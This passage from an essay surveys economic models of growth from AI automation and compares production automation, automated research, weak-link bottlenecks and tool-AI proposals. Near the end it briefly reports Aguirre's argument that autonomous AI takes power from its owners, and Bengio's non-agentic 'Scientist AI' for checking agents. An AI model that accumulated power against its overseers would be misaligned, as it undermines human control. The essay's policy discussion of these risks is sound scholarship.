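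The numbers in this example come from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses the model's 18 percent growth rate as the benchmark for a fully automated economy, but points out that other combinations of investment, productivity and wear give the same rate. If the economy invested 25 percent of its output and 5 percent of machines wore out each year, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to reach 18 percent growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the US capital stock at 3.5 times yearly output, which means each dollar of capital produces only about 29 cents a year. At 29 cents, the same investment and wear would give growth of only about 2 percent, even with full automation. Today's capital is a rough guide at best to machines built to replace people, but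 the comparison shows that full automation is not enough by itself for fast growth. The machines must also be cheap for what they produce, or people must invest a much larger share of output.

Ordinary technological progress would then speed up growth further. If machines in the first example became 2 percent more productive each year, growth would rise from 18 to 24 percent within ten years, without any AI doing research. In the extreme case Trammell and Korinek describe, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

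Natural resources are the obvious limit, since nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek include land as an input that earns 5 percent of income, which is more than natural resources earn now. Growth then settles at a constant rate:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

With capital's share at 33 percent, as they assume for today, technology growth of 1 percent a year gives output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replace all labour, capital's share rises to 95 percent, and the same technology growth gives output growth of 20 percent. Land prevents a mathematical explosion, but growth is still more than ten times as fast. Without any technological progress, growth in this version would eventually stop, but human researchers working at their present pace would be enough to sustain it.

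Growth could accelerate with less than full automation. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines can build more machines without people, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. The stock of machines can then multiply as before. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people in consumer industries is one and capital's share there is 0.4, an 18 percent annual rise in machines raises consumption by about 7 percent a year. With an elasticity below one, the supply of people would limit consumption no matter how many machines there were. Latham-Proença also assumes an elasticity of one for partial automation, and estimates growth of 7.7 percent if machines do half of the work that people do now and 12.1 percent if they do three quarters.

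### Why automated research is the less certain route

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate" under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. If machines do all the research but people still do the production, and returns to research are about one third, long-run technology growth rises from a third to half the rate of population growth. With population growing by 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

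Automating research could first bring a burst of faster progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, enough to double the world's research workforce. The burst would fade if research remained the only automated activity, but they think it would probably speed up the development of machines that can do everything else. Automated research would then matter mainly by bringing automated production sooner.

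Automating research has a wider range of possible outcomes than automating production. Automating research alone could cause explosive growth if the returns to research turned out to be above one, for example because a single very large AI system gains more from extra computing power than a group of people gains from extra members. It could also raise growth less than expected if new technology depends on what people learn from making and using things, because even a vast number of brilliant virtual researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply that information.

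The two kinds of automation also strengthen each other. In Trammell and Korinek's model without land, once machines do all production, growth explodes if they also do any significant share of research, whatever the returns. The model therefore supports automating production as the more reliable route to fast growth, but it also implies that automating research has its largest effect after production is automated.

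### What research has contributed so far

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a historical argument for the same view. The essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, criticises the leaders of AI companies for expecting most of AI's benefits to come through science. Erdil and Barnett accept that using AI for research alone would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use.

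Erdil and Barnett start from official US statistics for 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of the TFP growth to research paid for by private firms. Public research is much smaller in scale but benefits more people outside it, and they cite an estimate that it explains about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about 20 percent of labour productivity growth. Additional capital per worker accounts for about half of labour productivity growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, practical experience and the spread of existing knowledge.

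Spending roughly matches these shares. Americans invest about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital has contributed about five times as much to productivity growth as private research.

One percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett believe is around five times the effect of one percent more research. The economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They infer that anyone who wants AI to produce as much economic value as possible should automate the work that accounts for the most total pay, which is ordinary work. The economy would then be much larger, so it could invest more and would gain more from learning by doing.

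### How far the past is a guide

The 20 percent figure depends on how one counts capital. Better technology also leads to more investment, so some of the growth that statisticians credit to capital would not have happened without research. With labour's share at 0.6, a 0.4-point contribution to TFP eventually leads to about 0.67 points of growth in output per person, which would be about 35 percent of labour productivity growth instead of 20 percent.

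An input's share of past growth also depends on how quickly that input grew. Research employment rose by a few percent a year over this period. If AI multiplied research effort a hundredfold, research's earlier share would be little help in predicting the result. The same problem applies to ordinary labour, which contributed almost nothing to growth in output per hour because nobody could manufacture workers. The case for replacing ordinary labour therefore depends on the 0.6 and the reinvestment argument, with little support from the historical shares.

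Cost also changes the comparison between labour and research. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, one percent more labour has five times the effect of one percent more research but costs about 20 times as much. An extra dollar spent on research labour would therefore add about four times as much output as a dollar spent on labour in general. They also discuss the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, in which all TFP growth comes from research and one percent more research raises output by about 0.3 percent. A dollar spent on research would then be about ten times as productive as one spent on labour in general, although its benefits could take decades to arrive.

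Firms do not act on this difference because most of the benefits of research go to other people. A company that discovers a better battery earns only part of what it is worth to customers, competitors and later inventors. Low spending on research is therefore weak evidence that research has little value. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this objection, but doubt that research could explain most TFP growth when so many other things affect productivity. This spread of benefits also supports part of their case, because companies will tend to use AI where it earns them money, even if society would gain more from using it elsewhere.

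The best use of artificial workers also depends on how many there are. The first ones would probably add more output in research, where adding the equivalent of 5 percent of the workforce could double total research effort. But each further doubling takes twice as many new workers as the last and raises output by the same percentage or less. An artificial workforce many times larger than the human one would be more useful spread across the economy, because it would produce the goods needed to build more artificial workers.

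Another objection is that AI research may be one of the first occupations that companies automate. AI researchers earn very high salaries, AI companies know the work well and keep detailed records of it, and little regulation restricts its automation. One excellent idea can also make up for many failures, whereas a system that performs surgery must almost never make a mistake. Trammell and Korinek cite a study in which scientists and researchers had the highest exposure to language models of 11 groups of occupations. Erdil and Barnett reply that most research jobs need so many abilities beyond abstract reasoning that AI will take over much ordinary work first. They also expect that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit self-improving software. They do not separately consider research on chip design, which has by far the largest effect in the model of Davidson and colleagues.

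Research may also matter for reasons that GDP does not capture. A country that automated only chip design, computer security and weapons research might gain more power over its rivals than one that automated shops and offices, even if its output grew less. Governments might push for automated research first for that reason, regardless of how much it added to growth. A cure for a common cancer could also be worth far more to people than the output it adds. These are good reasons to value automated research, but they don't show which kind of automation adds more to growth.

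Korinek and colleagues compare the two directly over a short period. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, about half of all cognitive work. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15.4 percent a year, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. Research receives a fixed share of GDP in this model, so research spending also rises by about a third. If that increase lasted for decades, it would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but very little of the gain arrives by 2030.

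The effect of research is small largely because of how they built the model. AI does not increase the number of researchers beyond what a larger budget can buy, and the pace of AI improvement is an input to each scenario. The authors call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, since the model omits important ways in which research speeds up automation. The result is good evidence that ordinary science would contribute little within a few years, but it does not address how much AI research would contribute to AI's own progress.

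### GATE: computing power, automation and investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the reinvestment argument into a simulation of the world economy. Each year, society divides its output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The available computing power depends on the number of chips, their efficiency and the efficiency of the software.

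Part of this computing power trains AI models, and larger training runs produce models that can perform more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do, while people move to the others. The added output pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 in the default version, so the tasks left to people limit total output.

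GATE holds technology outside chips and software constant. In the model, AI does not discover medicines or materials and affects output only by doing people's work. The GATE paper warns that this could make its growth estimates too low. The omission makes the model useful for testing whether replacing labour would be enough to drive growth without automated science, but not whether growth would be possible without research on AI itself, because spending on better chips and software is an essential part of the model's feedback loop.

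When Epoch AI announced the model, it gave growth rates during the period of automation of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and can exceed 30 percent when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. These rates depend on automation continuing. If it stopped at 30 percent of tasks, growth would soon slow, because at an elasticity of about 0.6, even unlimited digital workers in those tasks could raise the total supply of labour only about 2.5-fold.

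Potlogea and Ho also tried to make the model less optimistic. They assumed that AI developers ignore how their research benefits others, that investors see a 50 percent chance of automation never getting past 30 percent of tasks, and that workers who lose their tasks cannot move to new ones. With all three assumptions, growth in the model was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

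Potlogea and Ho admit that some of the results are hard to believe. In GATE's default version, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Either investors were missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something they could see, possibly the cost of robots. GATE assumes that software can replace people in every task, including physical ones, without the cost of additional equipment. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions and recommends using them to understand how parts of the economy interact, since the numbers are much less reliable.

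### Growth at the speed of computing power

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every job with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Essential or "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science, has to increase for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows. The arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics is too.

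He finds that machines eventually take on all the essential work. Suppose AI produced energy while only people moved goods. As computing power grew, energy would become abundant and transport would hold back the economy. An extra delivery would grow in value until it was worth more than the computing power a machine would need to make it. Society would then assign machines to deliveries as well. People might still do some essential work alongside machines, but output would no longer depend on them.

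From then on, total output is roughly the sum of what computers produce and what people produce. Only the computers' part keeps growing, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo's figures imply that the world's computing power grew by about 29 percent a year from 1980 to 2007. People still earn wages, but no worker can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job.

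AI in science adds to this growth. Each improvement in technology makes all the computers in production more productive, so the growth rate becomes the growth rate of computing power multiplied by one plus the returns to research. The following figures assume returns of 0.32 and computing power that grows by 20 percent a year:

| Where society uses AI | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| Science only | 6.4 percent |
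| Production only | 20 percent |
| Production and science | 26.4 percent |

About three quarters of the growth comes from using AI in production. But after 20 years, an economy that used AI for both production and science would be almost three times as rich as one that used it only for production.

Growth doesn't explode in any of these cases, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In reality, chips are part of output, and research makes them better. If AI did that research, computing power would grow faster, and some of the growth in the "production only" row would be attributable to research. His result therefore shows how the gains divide between science and production for a given path of computing power, but not what determines that path. Davidson and colleagues expect automated research to have most of its effect on that path.

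### What this view implies for partial restraint

On this view, a ban on AI systems that do AI research would reduce economic growth only slightly. Human researchers would continue to improve AI, companies would continue to build data centres, and general artificial workers would arrive somewhat later. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from more computing power, and less from the thinking of human or AI researchers.

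A ban on general artificial workers would eliminate most of the extra growth from AI, because the supply of labour would again depend on the number of people. In the example based on Restrepo's formula, growth would fall from 26.4 to 6.4 percent a year. That is still three times the historical rate for the United States, but after 20 years the economy would be about 3 percent of the size it would have reached without the ban.

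How little the ban on AI research would reduce output depends on how long it delayed the arrival of general artificial workers. If growth were 2 percent a year before they arrived and 18 percent afterwards, a two-year delay would leave output at any later date about 25 percent lower than without the ban. A ten-year delay would leave it more than 75 percent lower.

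## The view that weak links keep gains small until almost everything is automated

Many economists expect AI's effect on growth to stay small for decades, whether it automates research or ordinary work, because people will still do some essential tasks and those tasks will hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Today there are more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that they do much more than read scans. When machines do part of a job well, the rest of it can become more valuable.

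Economists who take this view have models in which growth can still explode once machines do everything, but they expect a long wait first. During that wait, AI could be extremely good at much of the economy's work and raise output only modestly.

### What unlimited output in some tasks is worth

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti provide the most detailed version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let M be the output of those tasks, N the output of all other tasks, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution. Total output Y is then given by

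Y^(−k) = a · N^(−k) + b · M^(−k), with k = (1 − σ)/σ

where a and b are fixed weights. If σ is below one, k is positive, so the term with M shrinks to zero as M grows without limit. In competitive markets, each term's share of the right side equals that group's share of costs. If the automated tasks had a cost share of s, removing their term leaves a fraction 1 − s of the original total:

Y_new^(−k) = (1 − s) · Y_old^(−k)

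Solving for output gives

Y_new / Y_old = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is small and σ is 0.5, the percentage gain in output equals the tasks' share of costs. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume it earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

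| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of costs | GDP multiple, σ = 0.3 | GDP multiple, σ = 0.5 | GDP multiple, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 percent | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly all work | 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

(For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti give a gain of 18 percent, but their formula gives 19.)

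The formula doesn't account for workers moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If all cognitive workers moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the amount of labour in those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. If the capital used in those tasks doubled as well, GDP would be about 2.4 times its original level. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the 19 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years and the larger figures to the long run.

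### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity, σ, of 0.3. They infer it from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Those estimates should be higher than σ, because when machines get cheaper, firms can automate more tasks as well as use more machines in those already automated. One literature survey puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7.

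They also cite spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have bought so much more of it that its share of income would have risen. The share did rise in the late 1990s, from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than businesses found valuable uses for more of it, as an elasticity below one implies.

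This is good evidence about computers that could do only certain kinds of work, but weaker evidence about AI that can move into new kinds of work, because such AI would also change which tasks people have to do. Estimates of σ also vary. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, use 0.5 and note that some published estimates are above one. As the table shows, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the effect of unlimited cognitive work from a 19 percent gain in GDP to more than a tripling.

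### Seventy years of automation

Automation has made countries rich, even if abundance in a few tasks is worth little. Jones and Tonetti find that it has been the main source of productivity growth in the United States, but that the gains come well after a machine takes over a task. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost about the same, so it saves almost nothing at first. It gains later because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have.

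They calculate the gain with the equation

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machine advantage

The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. Baseline growth comes from people's own improvement and all other sources. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, capital's share averaged 35 percent, and the machine advantage was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. That leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 percent a year. Official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

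To find out how much growth depended on automating new tasks, they imagine that after 1950 machines had improved as fast as they really did but had never taken over another task. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950, compared with 81 percent in 2023. Without the new automation, the economy loses at least 87 percent of its TFP growth after 1950. Tasks done by machines become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with an actual share of 42 percent in 2023, and further improvements to those machines then add almost nothing. With σ at 0.1, the loss is at least 57 percent.

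The loss is smaller in some industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced TFP growth by 57 percent in car manufacturing and by 50 percent in both retail and software, but by only 20 percent in computer manufacturing, because productivity there also grew rapidly for other reasons. All these figures assume that inventors would have improved machines at the same pace even if nobody could use them for anything new, which Jones and Tonetti admit is unlikely.

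The weakest part of the study is how it measures automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to search the literature on each industry. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle perform, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. The average of these estimates implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in private business, and about 4 percent in computer manufacturing.

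The results depend heavily on this rate. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour becomes more productive. At σ = 0.3, a rate of 1.7 percent adds about 2.4 percent a year to a measure of labour productivity that grew by only 2.3 percent, so it accounts for all of that growth. If the true rate were half as high, more than a point of growth would need another explanation, and the machine advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Automation would then explain almost none of the growth in TFP. Jones and Tonetti report no freeze result for that case. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

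The 87 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the mechanism behind it. With any elasticity below one, improving machines in a fixed set of tasks eventually adds almost nothing to output. So in the long run, widening the range of tasks an AI system can do would matter more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

### Forecasts for the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti then use their historical estimates to simulate the future. In the simulations, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume returns to research of one third and try two speeds of machine improvement. In the business-as-usual case, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business. In the computer case, machines throughout the economy have the 9.5-point advantage found in computer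 manufacturing.

In the business-as-usual case, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the computer case, growth reaches 6 percent by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. In updated results that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the computer case rises to 13 percent.

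In the computer case, the length of the process is more informative than the dates, which call for some caution because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend. Even when machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, it takes about 40 years for the weak links to disappear and growth to explode.

Growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task by some date. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth instead falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their own work. In the business-as-usual case, growth looks the same in both scenarios for 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not rule out an eventual explosion or make one more likely.

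Jones and Tonetti also examine an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks left to people approaches zero but never reaches it. Whether growth then explodes depends approximately on the ratio

Φ = (people's own improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year and output growing by 3 percent, the computer case gives a value of about 2. The business-as-usual case is just below one, at 0.95 by a more exact calculation. Growth then eventually settles at 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there.

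The approximate formula implies that an automation rate of 1.75 percent would be enough to make growth explode, barely more than the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti use. If the true rate were half the one they use and nothing else changed, long-run growth would be only about 1.3 percent. The model is therefore unreliable for the very long run. Its prediction of slow change over the next few decades is more reliable, provided that AI takes over tasks about as quickly as earlier machines did.

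### Weak links inside research

Research also consists of tasks, so the weak-link argument applies to the view that automating research would make growth explode. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development. Like them, he measures the importance of automated tasks by their share of costs.

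Their formula can be applied to research effort instead of output to show how much weak links limit the gains. If machines had unlimited output in tasks that make up half of research costs, total research effort would double at σ = 0.5 and rise by about 35 percent at σ = 0.3. With returns to research of 0.32, technology would eventually be about 25 percent higher in the first case and 10 percent higher in the second. Even if the automated tasks made up 90 percent of research costs, technology would only about double at σ = 0.5 and rise by 37 percent at σ = 0.3. These gains in technology are all level effects, spread over decades.

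In a paper with the same title as his talk, Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) almost instantly, but people must still "decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". Such decisions may take up little of a research budget today, but they would take up most of it as everything else in research became cheap. The pace of discovery would then depend on how quickly people could make these decisions.

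This view is a strong objection to expecting an explosion from AI that writes code and runs experiments under human direction, but a weaker one if AI also learns to choose the experiments. Anthropic's tests of Claude's research judgement are relevant because they measure progress on what may be one of the last weak links in AI research. Physical experiments and the supply of computing power could remain weak links even if AI acquires that judgement.

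### Fast growth despite weak links

An elasticity below one does not always mean slow growth. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, yet growth in their extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent a year in 2030. They estimate the direct gain in productivity by multiplying labour's share of income, the fraction of people's tasks that AI performs, and the average saving on each:

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI performs | Gain in TFP | Gain in GDP | GDP growth that year |
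|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 0.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 3.1 percent | 8.3 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Extreme | 30 percent | 13.4 percent | 32.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it performs, and 90 percent of its use replaces people instead of assisting them. Added capital contributes more to the rise in GDP than higher TFP does, because machines that do people's work have to be built. The capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

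Acemoglu reached his much lower forecast with the same kind of multiplication, and the modest scenario comes close to his result. The gap between a negligible effect and 15 percent growth therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over by 2030 and how much it will save, rather than from disagreement about economic theory. In the extreme scenario, the share of people's work that AI has automated rises from about 1 percent in mid-2026 to 27 percent at the start of 2030. That is roughly 9 percent of the remaining work each year, about five times the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti use.

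Weak links would still stop this growth eventually. AI does only cognitive work in these scenarios, and cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited output in all of these occupations would raise GDP by about 60 percent. If all the displaced workers moved to other occupations and capital there grew in proportion, GDP could be a little more than four times as high, which is about ten years of growth at 15 percent. Such growth would need robots as well to continue for longer, and Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they do not model robots.

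Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Research receives the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so if AI raised GDP by 5 percent, the research budget would also rise by 5 percent. Ideas would then grow only about 5 percent faster, for example at 1.05 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the growth of ideas rises only from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year by 2030.

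Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because new ideas in their model make people more productive but never automate a task or improve AI. If AI has to speed up its own development to become as capable as the extreme scenario assumes, automated research contributes much more than they estimate.

### How quickly people's tasks have to disappear

Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode despite weak links if the tasks left to people shrink fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as capital's share of income is stable and there are no other sources of productivity growth, the condition is easy to see:

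growth of output per person = people's own improvement + x/(1 − σ)

Steady growth of 20 percent at σ = 0.3 would require x to be about 14 percent, which would halve the number of human tasks every five years. At σ = 0.5, about 10 percent would be enough. Growth can keep rising only if x keeps rising, and output can become infinite at a definite date only if the human share reaches zero by then. Davidson and colleagues concede that an explosion eventually requires full automation. An economy could still grow very fast for years before it reached that point.

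Past automation has not accelerated in this way. Jones and Tonetti's estimates, which they obtained from ChatGPT, put the share of tasks done by machines at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That share rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year in the first 25 years, but by only 0.4 points a year after 2000. If the rate increased to a steady two points a year, machines would take over the remaining 19 percent in less than ten years. They would take over about 11 percent of the remaining human tasks in the first year and more than 60 percent in the ninth, so growth would accelerate sharply even with automation constant at two points a year.

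Jones expects the last tasks to be automated slowly. He and Tonetti give the examples of caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. He also points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005.

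Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, disputes this. Its author expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that a century of data on automation is a poor guide because earlier machines each did one kind of task, whereas recent AI can apply what it learns in one task to others. It also argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle to general-purpose robots. Its best evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Those are largely software tasks, and the author assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

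The post's better argument is that some tasks are not essential to growth. People may go on caring for dementia patients and playing professional sports, but an economy doesn't need more of either to build more factories and robots. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so a permanent human role in any of them limits all output. If some human work is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, output could grow rapidly without it, although more machines could not provide more human care to people who wanted it.

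The value of each capability also depends on the order in which tasks are automated. At σ = 0.5, unlimited output in tasks that make up half of costs doubles GDP. Extending it from 90 to 95 percent of costs also doubles GDP, from 10 to 20 times its original level, but requires automating only a tenth as much additional work. On this view, forgoing AI in a small part of the economy sacrifices little growth while people still do most other work, but could sacrifice most of it once machines do nearly everything else. The loss would be the same whether the missing capability was judgement in research or the ability to rewire a house, as long as the work was essential and people could not do it faster.

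## The view that tools under human direction would deliver most of the benefits

If people keep doing some essential work for decades, giving up a few AI capabilities slows growth only a little during that time. Advocates of tool AI reach a similar conclusion by starting from the capabilities they think are too dangerous to build. They argue that the rest would still provide most of what people want from AI.

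### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence (competence at mental work). Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He thinks people are so effective, and so hard for software to replace, because they have all three properties at once. A system with all three at or above the level of the best people would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building it.

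Systems with only one of the properties worry him least. His examples in the chapter *Engineering the future* are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management. He also proposes combining several limited systems into a larger one that is general and capable, but whose parts work together in ways people can follow. People would make the important decisions, and any autonomous part would have a guaranteed maximum failure rate, like those engineers give for aircraft.

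Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the same institute, makes the case more simply in *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He argues that such tools can do almost everything people are excited about using AI for, including developing medicines, preventing road deaths, improving energy technology and teaching. He thinks AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond this. He would let companies sell any tool that met national safety standards, and hold back AGI until its developers could show they could control it.

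These definitions of a tool are wider than the one used so far. Tegmark counts a driverless taxi as a tool because it is autonomous but narrow, even though it replaces a driver and nobody directs each trip. A ban on systems with all three properties would still let machines take over some ordinary work, and Aguirre expects large numbers of workers to lose their jobs even without AGI.

Aguirre has since put more weight on autonomy and on the replacement of workers. His later paper *Control Inversion* argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it gives its owners less power and takes more for itself. In *A Better Path for AI*, an essay series he discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast in May 2026, he opposes the race to automate work as well as the race to superintelligence, and calls for purpose-built tools with legal liability, limits on access and external safeguards. If replacing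 ordinary labour is the main source of fast growth, as Trammell and Korinek, among others, argue, this later proposal would give up much more of the growth from AI than a ban on superintelligence alone.

### Research without general agents

Most versions of the intelligence explosion involve an agent that improves itself. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that this confuses self-improving technology with a self-improving agent. AI research is a collection of tasks, he wrote, and developers can automate those tasks one at a time with specialised systems. One system might search for better training methods while another tests the results. AI technology would then improve itself with increasing speed, but the improvement would happen across the whole development process rather than inside any one machine.

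Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited resources in a limited time, as a translation program does, and developing new services is itself one of the services. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. People would guide the development of applications, because somebody has to decide what a product should do. Basic research on algorithms could run quickly with little guidance, since nothing it produced would act in the world until people built it into an application. Drexler concludes that under these conditions self-transforming agents become "optional, rather than overwhelmingly valuable".

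Some of the services he describes would be agents with limited tasks, and he warns that the same technology could help people build dangerous general agents or commit crimes. Four years later, in a post revisiting the report, he judged that his model of how AI would develop fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes a more restrictive design with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world but have no goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. The system would keep no memory of earlier questions, which is meant to stop it from forming long-term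 plans.

In research, this system would take the existing data, weigh the competing theories, and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would then carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results would go back into the data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to accelerate science dramatically. They also want to use the system to check AI agents' actions and help design safer superintelligence. They acknowledge that the risks of agency could return if people asked the system for plans of action, and that anyone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into it.

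Drexler and Bengio both reject the assumption that automating research requires general agents, but their proposals would have different effects on growth. The growth models don't include autonomy as a separate factor, so if Drexler's services could do nearly all tasks, they would set off the same feedback loops as an artificial workforce. A society that banned general agents would then lose little growth, but it would also have handed most work to machines, which Aguirre wants to avoid.

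Bengio's design leaves experiments to people, so experiments could become a weak link. Suppose that they make up 30 percent of research costs, that AI provides unlimited amounts of everything else, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Total research effort then rises a little more than threefold under Jones and Tonetti's formula. With returns to research of 0.32, technology eventually ends up about 47 percent higher, and output per person about 90 percent higher. This gain is very large, but it would be spread over decades and would not permanently raise the growth rate. Having robots run the experiments would remove this limit, but also one of the points at which people are in control.

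Tegmark would restrict research more than either of them. In the 2026 Democracy Now! interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he called for a "red line" against recursive self-improvement, his term for AI that creates its own successors. Drexler considers fast recursive improvement of basic AI technology manageable. Advocates of tool AI agree that people should stay in charge, but they disagree about whether to restrict the capability that has the largest effect in the models of Davidson and colleagues.

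### Three claims about what tools would deliver

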